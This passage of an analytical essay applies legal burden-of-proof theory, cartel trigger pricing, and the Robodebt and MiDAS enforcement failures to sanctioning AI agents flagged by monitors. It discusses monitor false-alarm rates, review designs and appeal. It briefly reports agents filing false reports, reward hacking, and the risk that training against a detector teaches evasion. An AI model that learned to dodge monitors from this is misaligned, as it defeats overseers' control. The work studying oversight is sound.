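One solution is to bind the overseer in advance. This is easier with software, because an automated overseer can apply the same cutoff to every flag. But the developers can still change the cutoff, and they have an obvious reason to do so once they find that 99 percent of the flags are false. Legal systems also restrict the people who decide cases. In *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2020) use arguments about information, commitment and incentives to explain several features of American criminal justice, including strict jury instructions.

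Commitment achieves less if the overseer also promises that only a small share of its sanctions will be mistaken. Pei and Strulovici study a designer who fixes the probability of conviction in advance, subject to a limit on the share of convictions that are wrongful. When the gain from crime is small relative to the punishment, this designer can do no better than a judge could by convicting on the probability of guilt, with either separate or aggregated charges. The limit prevents strong deterrence. An overseer that promises to keep mistaken sanctions to at most 10 percent of the total can't rely on flags alone to hold misbehaviour at 1 run in 10,000, because at that rate almost all flagged agents would be innocent.

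### Choosing a rule by its effect on conduct

*Burden of Proof* argues that a legal system should set its standard of evidence according to how changing it would affect people's conduct. To see how much this can matter in the running example, suppose that agents misbehave in 1 percent of runs if the overseer ignores flags, and that either pausing or removing every flagged agent would reduce this to 1 in 10,000. The losses are those in the three-act table.

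| Response to every flag | Misbehaving runs in 10,000 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 100 | 10,000 |
| Pause the agent | 1 | 219 |
| Remove the agent | 1 | 6,009 |

A policy of removing every flagged agent is better than ignoring flags because it prevents 99 violations. Removal looks much worse than doing nothing if the overseer considers only a single case, where the expected loss is about 59 if it removes the agent and 0.9 if it does nothing. Pausing flagged agents is far better than either policy, so the case for removal depends on pauses failing to deter violations.

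The table leaves out what economists call *chilling*, an effect that Kaplow considers central. A rule that sanctions innocent people can discourage them from doing useful things that look like offences. For example, a doctor may turn away high-risk patients for fear of a mistaken malpractice verdict. Similarly, an operator might stop using agents for authorised security tests because monitors often wrongly flag these tests as attacks.

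The best standard then balances deterrence against chilling. Suppose the overseer relaxes the standard just enough to raise the expected sanction for a violation by one unit. Let *n*ᵥ be the number of violations that each extra unit of expected sanction deters, and *n*ₗ the number of legitimate tasks that each extra unit chills. Let *h* be the harm from a violation, *g* the violator's gain from it, and *v* the value of a legitimate task that the operator is on the verge of giving up. Rearranging Kaplow's condition gives the likelihood ratio that evidence should have before the overseer acts on it:

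$$\frac{n_l\,v}{n_v\,(h-g)}$$

The threshold rule also requires a certain likelihood ratio, which is *a*/*b* times the number of innocent runs for each guilty one. But it counts all the runs that the overseer might judge, whereas Kaplow's formula counts only those in which the rule would change the agent's conduct. According to *Burden of Proof*, the best standard can therefore correspond to any probability of guilt. Weak evidence should be enough if a violation does terrible harm and the rule would discourage very little useful work. Even strong evidence may not be enough if most violations would happen anyway and much useful work is at risk.

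Suppose the sanction is 20, a violation does 100 units of harm, and the monitor has its usual error rates. The expected sanction is 18 for a violation and 0.2 for a legitimate task, so the rule deters violations that would gain the agent less than 18 and chills only tasks worth less than 0.2. Deterring a violation saves society at least 82, so the rule is worthwhile as long as it chills no more than 410 legitimate tasks for each violation it deters. But if the monitor flags 40 percent of legitimate tasks, as in the earlier example of authorised security tests, the rule chills tasks worth up to 8. It may do more harm than good if it chills more than about ten of them for each violation it deters.

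To apply this rule, the overseer has to know how many agents or operators are on the verge of changing their conduct. *Burden of Proof* concedes that this is hard to find out, but replies that a rule based on the probability of guilt needs almost the same information. The base rate depends on how people respond to the rule, so predicting the base rate under a new standard requires predicting how people will behave under it. A system designer who aims for a certain probability of guilt might even find that several standards produce it, or that none does.

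The earlier thresholds for restraint still apply. *Burden of Proof* gives separate treatment to decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug or permit a merger. In these decisions, the authority should weigh the probability and size of the benefits and harms. An overseer that pauses an agent because of what the agent might do next is making this kind of decision. The argument from conduct applies when the overseer penalises an agent for something it has already done, in order to influence what agents do in future.

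### Punishing firms that everyone knows are innocent

Punishment can be rational even when everyone knows that nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price can fall either because a firm has cheated by producing more or because demand is weak.

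The firms agree on a *trigger price*. If the market price falls below it, they start a price war, in which they all produce more for a fixed period and earn lower profits, and then return to the agreed output. A firm that secretly overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the added risk of a price war, so no firm cheats.

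Every price war in the model is therefore a response to weak demand, and the firms know that none of them has cheated. They still have to start a price war when the price is low, because if they overlooked low prices, a firm could overproduce without consequences and the agreement would collapse.

This pattern may have occurred in the American rail freight industry of the 1880s, which Green and Porter think fits their assumptions well. They illustrate the model with a ten-week price war that starts about once a year, and note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the railways. If the model is right, the railways spent about a fifth of the time punishing one another for chance falls in demand. The data can't rule out cheating, but they are consistent with firms sustaining such a system for years.

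An overseer has a harder task than the cartel. During a price war, each firm does best by producing more as long as the others do, so the firms carry out the punishment out of self-interest. An overseer gains nothing from the mere removal of a probably innocent agent, so it has to care about the effect on future conduct, and agents have to be able to see whether it keeps to its rule. However, an overseer can read a particular agent's log, whereas Green and Porter's firms can't single out a suspect and have to punish everyone.

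### Is it acceptable to punish the innocent knowingly?

With misbehaviour at 1 run in 10,000, an overseer that sanctions every flagged agent punishes about 111 innocent agents for each guilty one. The overseer believes that each flagged agent is almost certainly innocent, but sanctions it to deter the others. Every system of punishment makes mistakes, but whoever imposes a sanction usually believes that the accused is guilty. The knowledge requirement forbids the overseer's sanction if it expresses blame, even if the overseer calls it a pause.

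*Burden of Proof* gives reasons to distrust judging a system by the ratio of guilty to innocent among those it punishes. If a system deters all offences and makes only rare mistakes, every sanction it imposes is mistaken. A system that punishes people at random when everyone offends does better on this test, because all those it punishes are guilty, although it is clearly worse to live under.

A stricter standard of proof can also lead to more wrongful sanctions, because it can weaken deterrence. Suppose an overseer investigates every incident. Under a lenient standard there are 10 incidents, and 20 percent of the investigations end with a sanction against an innocent agent, so there are two wrongful sanctions. A stricter standard halves that rate to 10 percent, but if weaker deterrence raises the number of incidents to 40, there are four. Someone who cares only about minimising wrongful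 sanctions should then prefer the lenient standard.

These replies won't persuade a critic who thinks that punishing someone you believe to be innocent is wrong no matter what it prevents. *Burden of Proof* evaluates rules by their effects on people's wellbeing and leaves such rights-based objections aside. A less absolute position is to count wrongful punishment as an additional harm. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* suggests that some legal systems already do something like this. It argues that the common-law standard of proof may provide the strongest incentives, while the higher civil-law standard may reflect a trade-off between incentives and avoiding mistakes as an end in itself.

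In the running example, such a harm doesn't have to be very large to change the result. Removing every flagged agent reduces the total loss from 10,000 to 6,009 but removes about 100 innocent agents. If each wrongful removal were 40 units worse than the 60 already counted, removing flagged agents would be no better than ignoring the flags. Pausing every flagged agent would still be better than ignoring the flags unless each wrongful pause were about 98 units worse than assumed.

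### Do AI agents respond to sanctions?

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent compares the expected outcomes of its possible actions. Ye and Steinhardt note that the classical assumptions of rationality do not hold for language models, whose behaviour depends on their training and prompts and can change unexpectedly. A sanction might influence such an agent through what it reads as it works, through training, or not at all.

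An agent can respond to the rule while it works only if it knows the rule and acts as though it wants to avoid the sanction. There is some evidence that language-model agents adapt to incentives. Fish and colleagues (2024), whom Ye and Steinhardt cite, found that pricing agents competing for profit settled on prices above the competitive level, which is what Green and Porter's cartel tries to achieve. In Ye and Steinhardt's own simulations, false reports by badly trained agents mostly followed the incentives, but those by agents prompted to win at all costs did not always, so a prompt may outweigh the incentives.

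It is less clear that sanctions make these agents behave better. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let language models sanction one another in a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if all contribute but each player is tempted to let the others contribute. Ye and Steinhardt report that reasoning models were less cooperative in this study. Under the simple theory of deterrence, better reasoning should, if anything, help an agent see that a large enough sanction makes cheating unprofitable. But a player that reasons well may also notice that it can leave the sanctioning to others.

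Ye and Steinhardt's tests of reporting systems don't establish whether the rule changes the agents' behaviour, because they score each system by which agents it removes. Removing bad agents improves average conduct even if no agent changes its behaviour. The agents also kept only their five most recent rounds in context, so they could soon lose anything they had learned from an earlier sanction.

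An overseer can test deterrence more easily than a legislature can. It can run copies of one agent under two different rules, tell each copy which rule applies, and compare the number of violations. If the threat of a sanction makes no difference, the argument for sanctioning agents that are probably innocent fails, and the overseer should count only the harm that a sanction prevents directly.

A developer can also use a sanction as a training signal by subtracting *S* from the reward for every flagged run. The model doesn't have to foresee the penalty, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward on average, which is good behaviour if the deterrence condition holds. The commitment problem is also less serious, since the training code penalises every flagged run, however rare misbehaviour has become.

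The danger of discouraging legitimate work is greater in training. Once misbehaviour is rare, nearly all the penalties fall on good runs, especially those that resemble an offence. If the monitor flags 40 percent of authorised security tests and the penalty is 11.2, the average penalty per test is about 4.5. The model would learn to avoid tests that earn less reward than that, and so would every copy of it. Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection instead of complying.

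Training may also change behaviour that the developer didn't intend to change. Ye and Steinhardt cite Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found a similar effect when models learned to exploit flaws in the reward during training. These findings give the developer a reason to test whether a penalty affects other behaviour too. They don't show how far its effects would spread, because the training in both studies encouraged bad behaviour rather than penalising it.

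A threat won't deter an agent that makes an honest mistake or that an attacker has hijacked, however large *S* is, because such misbehaviour doesn't involve weighing gains and losses. The overseer can still influence the people who deploy the agent. An operator that could lose its account has a reason to test its agents and limit their permissions, and the deterrence condition fits such decisions better because economists devised it for people and firms. But sanctioning operators also makes the objection about innocence harder to dismiss, because a false alarm that takes away people's livelihood wrongs them, whether or not an agent can be wronged.

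## How has automated enforcement on uncertain evidence worked in practice?

Governments have used software to penalise people on uncertain evidence. Two well-documented examples are Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits, and MiDAS, a system that accused unemployed people in Michigan of fraud. Both treated a mismatch in income records as proof of wrongdoing unless the person could explain it, and both ended in court settlements.

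### Robodebt

The Australian government ran Robodebt from about July 2015 to November 2019. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the latest settlement, the government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly figure with the income the person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

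Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stops work to study and claims a student benefit for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while studying. Her income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the method wrongly counts $13,000 of unreported income in the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, analysed official data for the royal commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, and reports the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments, about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit, and 5 to 10 percent of those on parenting payments.

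According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging. The court's figures don't show what share of the debts were wrong. The settlement includes a category for people who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected from them when it later recalculated their debts by another method.

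The scheme's main mistake was to treat a mismatch as strong evidence of underreporting, when honest people with irregular work produced mismatches too. If, to use invented figures, 5 percent of recipients had underreported their income, and the method flagged all of them and 90 percent of the honest ones, only 5.5 percent of the people flagged would have underreported.

The evidence fails the sensitivity test, although it looked personal because it started from the individual's own tax record. The student's mismatch would have appeared even though she reported every dollar. The tax record didn't show when she earned the money, so the scheme relied on an assumption about recipients in general, which was false for more than nine in ten of those with earnings.

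Officials may also have overestimated the base rate of overpayment. A summary of the inquiry's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, says the evidence showed that welfare fraud was "miniscule", though ministers had long given a different impression. This doesn't prove that overpayments were rare, because they can also result from honest mistakes. But evidence this weak could have justified a debt only if nearly everyone the scheme checked owed money.

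Asking people to explain the mismatch could have corrected the error, but many couldn't explain it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that they often needed bank statements and payslips from several years earlier, which the department had the power to obtain itself. Under the scheme, failing to answer counted against them. If 70 percent of people who owe money and 60 percent of people who owe nothing fail to answer, silence is weak evidence of a debt, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

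The court refers to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt claims, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death in their family or close circle. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A first settlement in 2021 paid about $112 million. The inquiry then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

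This led to a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. The court approved it on 23 June 2026. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to begin individually assessed ones in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The government had expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

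### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system, in 2013 to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

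Claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court in 2019, alleged that MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter and inferred fraud if the person had reported no income for one of those weeks. They also alleged that it inferred fraud when someone didn't answer an online questionnaire within ten days. Fraud requires intent, so even an actual reporting error would not have proved it.

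The state later acknowledged that the system had imposed large fines automatically, with no human checking the computer's conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 fraud cases and that a state review of some of them found 93 percent to be wrong. The review covered more than 20,000 claims (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

The 93 percent figure may not hold for cases outside the review, but even if MiDAS was right in all of them, more than a third of its accusations were false. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 percent of appeals, though innocent people are probably more likely to appeal.

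If only 7 percent of accusations are right, a threshold rule supports sanctioning everyone accused only if missing a fraud is at least 13 times as bad as punishing an innocent person. That ratio is hard to defend given the harm the sanctions did. Carr describes people losing wages, homes and the ability to rent or borrow. The agency had taken more than $14,000 from one worker and was demanding nearly $70,000 more, including a penalty of over $62,000.

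Michigan refunded the benefits it had wrongly taken and agreed in 2022 to pay a further $20 million. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes the plaintiffs' claim that the state seized property without due process. The settlement left out many of those accused. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, only people whose money or property was seized on or after 9 March 2015 could qualify. The lawyers' list included about 8,100 of the roughly 40,000 people accused. The court gave final approval in January 2024, almost nine years after the plaintiffs sued.

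### One speed limit, many ticket counts

Programmers also have to decide what counts as an offence, so better evidence would not have settled every question in these schemes. Shay and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* by recording a car's speed during an hour-long commute and asking 52 programmers, working separately, to write software to issue speeding tickets.

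The programmers all used the same speeds and speed limits, but their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some programmers allowed a margin or treated a stretch of speeding as a single offence, while others counted each reading separately. If a sensor takes one reading a second, six minutes of speeding could produce one ticket or 360. Results still varied, though less, in a group that received a specification reviewed by lawyers.

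When an AI agent tries a forbidden command forty times in a loop, its overseer has to decide how many violations to count. One program might record a single violation and another forty, and the agent might lose its access only under the second. A 91 percent confidence threshold doesn't resolve this, because the counts can differ even when there is no doubt that the agent issued the commands.

The overseer can find such problems by running a proposed rule on old logs before using it to sanction anyone. Outsiders can do the same if they can see the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available for independent experts to examine. If attackers might study a monitor, the overseer could show its rules to auditors without publishing them.

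### What follows an alarm about an AI agent

Developers of AI agents have mostly automated restraints, such as blocking an action, rather than punishments. Even at the 0.4 percent false alarm rate of Claude Code's monitor, a service that made a million harmless calls a day would have about 4,000 of them blocked. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take 25 people working eight-hour days.

Anthropic avoids most human review by calling in a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three calls. But a monitor that misunderstands a legitimate task will probably block it each time the agent tries, so the rule tends to send people the persistent errors, which a retry can't fix.

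OpenAI's monitor for long sessions pauses the agent and lets the user decide whether to continue. The user often knows best what they authorised, but they also want the work finished and may know little about the harm it could do to others. Leaving the decision to the user therefore works better when the agent has misunderstood instructions than when it is attacking outside systems.

Anthropic's published error rates are not directly comparable with Michigan's 93 percent, because that figure also depends on how often people committed fraud. The nearest equivalent for AI agents comes from METR, which checked a classifier after the Hugging Face incident and found that only three to six of ten flags were correct. A developer could produce a better figure by investigating a random sample of live alarms and reporting how many it confirmed. It would also have to sample runs without alarms to estimate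 how many violations the monitor missed.

### Sending missing evidence to review

Robodebt and MiDAS treated a missing answer as proof of wrongdoing. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a system for company AI agents that sends such cases to a person instead. It checks each action before it takes effect:

1. If any rule forbids the action, the system denies it, even if another rule permits it.
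2. Otherwise, the system sends the action to a human if a rule requires human approval, if required evidence is missing or unreliable, or if no rule covers the action.
3. The system allows whatever remains.

The rules require particular kinds of evidence. To release new software, for example, an agent might need an approved change request, test results and a plan for undoing the release. If the approval is missing, other documents can't make up for it. Even when the evidence is complete, the company may send the release to a person because it wants someone to take responsibility for it.

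A second model scores how trustworthy each piece of evidence is. Its scores do well at separating good evidence from bad but are poorly calibrated, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use them only to accept or reject evidence, not as probabilities. The rules determine what happens to the action.

In 60,000 synthetic cases, the system never allowed an action that it should have denied or sent to review. This is limited evidence, because the correct answers follow the same logic that the system enforces. Tests with individual safeguards removed are more informative. The system wrongly allowed actions in 29 percent of cases when the researchers removed the check for required evidence, and in 13 percent when they removed the rule that sends unfamiliar actions to review.

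The researchers also had two people label 150 invented scenarios based on European and Austrian regulations. The labellers judged that the system should allow 80 actions, send 20 to review and deny 50. The system again made no wrongful approvals, but only 70 cases called for review or denial, so the true rate of wrongful approvals could be as high as about 4 percent. It also sent 30 of the 80 permissible actions to review, so reviewers would have received 50 cases, 30 of which didn't need review.

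A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on the same scenarios. It also made no wrongful approvals, and sent only one permissible action to review. It sent three forbidden actions to review, which would do little harm if the reviewer refused them. But the test didn't show how the language model would handle the false or outdated evidence in the synthetic cases. The two labellers agreed on every scenario, unlike Jing and colleagues' annotators, which suggests that the scenarios were clearer than many real requests.

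VeriWeave still requires the agent to show that it has permission, much as Robodebt required recipients to explain themselves. An agent that can't produce an approval has to wait, but unlike Robodebt, VeriWeave doesn't record the missing evidence as wrongdoing. An overseer can reasonably put this burden on an agent that wants to act, particularly when the operator can easily supply the approval. To sanction an agent for a past act, the overseer should have to produce the evidence, since it usually holds the logs.

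### Notice, reasons, review and appeal

Public authorities try to prevent wrongful sanctions by telling the accused about the accusation, giving reasons, having a human review it and allowing an appeal. The same safeguards can help with AI agents, but some make sense only for the agent's operator.

| Safeguard | What it can correct | For the agent | For the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sanction imposed before anyone can answer | Useful while the agent is running | Needed for any lasting restriction |
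| Reasons | A mistaken record or a misread instruction | Enough to find a permitted way to do the task | The rule, the act and the evidence |
| Human review | An error by the monitor | Useful when blocks persist | Needed before a serious sanction |
| Appeal | A wrong finding that survived review | Makes sense only if the agent persists between runs | Needed for a lasting sanction |

#### Notice and reasons

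Notice has to arrive in time and reach someone who can use it. In 2014, Michigan's unemployment agency failed to give proper notice to people accused of fraud through its automated system, MiDAS, so they couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds. Notice sent to an AI instance that has stopped running is even less useful, so the overseer needs to reach the operator, but it may not know who that is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and is technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering agents to identifiable people or organisations.

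An accused agent that is still running can sometimes point to the instruction that authorised its action. But agents in the CAVE-Bench experiment often undid sound work when falsely accused, so an overseer should withdraw the agent's permission to make changes before asking it a neutral question, such as which instruction authorised a deletion.

People can dispute an accusation more specifically when they are told the reasons for it. An audit found that Michigan's unemployment agency needed to explain more clearly why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). When lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them, Carr writes. An accuser is more likely to notice that it lacks evidence if it has to state that evidence before imposing a sanction.

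VeriWeave, a system by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, records the rule behind each decision, the policy version in force and any evidence that was missing, outdated or contradictory. It also calculates what would have changed the decision. An operator could use this record to correct an expired approval within minutes. A full explanation might also help a dishonest agent, so an overseer may want to give the agent less detail than it gives the operator.

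#### Human review

Michigan's agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start checking MiDAS's findings. This helps only if the employees are willing to disagree with the computer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed its mistaken advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

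People can defer to the agent too. In Anthropic's study, the testers who missed most of the dangerous commands were approving what the agent proposed. A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may instead get used to dismissing alarms, including true ones. In either case, the overseer gets a human decision that involved little independent judgement.

When nearly all accusations are false, even a careful reviewer can confirm more false ones than true ones. Suppose that 7 percent of accusations are right, as in Michigan's review, and that a reviewer confirms 95 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. Only about 26 percent of the confirmed accusations would be true. If the reviewer defers to the machine and confirms 80 percent of the false ones, that share falls to about 8 percent.

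An overseer can measure how much reviewers defer to the monitor by mixing cases with known answers into their work and counting how many false accusations they confirm. It can also have reviewers read the log and record their own judgement before they see the monitor's score. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for removals and other serious sanctions.

#### Appeal

An appeal lets someone outside the original process correct a mistake, but it can be slow and expensive. Michigan's backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People took time off work for hearings, only to see the case dismissed. A successful appeal may also come too late for someone who has already lost a home.

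The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials generally refrain from collecting a debt while someone disputes it. An overseer of AI agents can't always wait, because a guilty agent could do more harm in the meantime. During an appeal, the overseer can keep a restraint such as narrower permissions in place, and can usually postpone sanctions such as a mark on the operator's account, a forfeited payment or the deletion of a model.

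A successful appeal may also reveal an error that affects many other cases. Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for debts, but the government kept using it for other people. The inquiry therefore recommended that the department identify significant tribunal decisions and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

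An overseer of AI agents can correct repeated mistakes faster than a welfare department could. If an appeal shows that a monitor mistook authorised security tests for attacks, the overseer can search its records for all sanctions based on that mistake and reverse them without waiting for each operator to complain.
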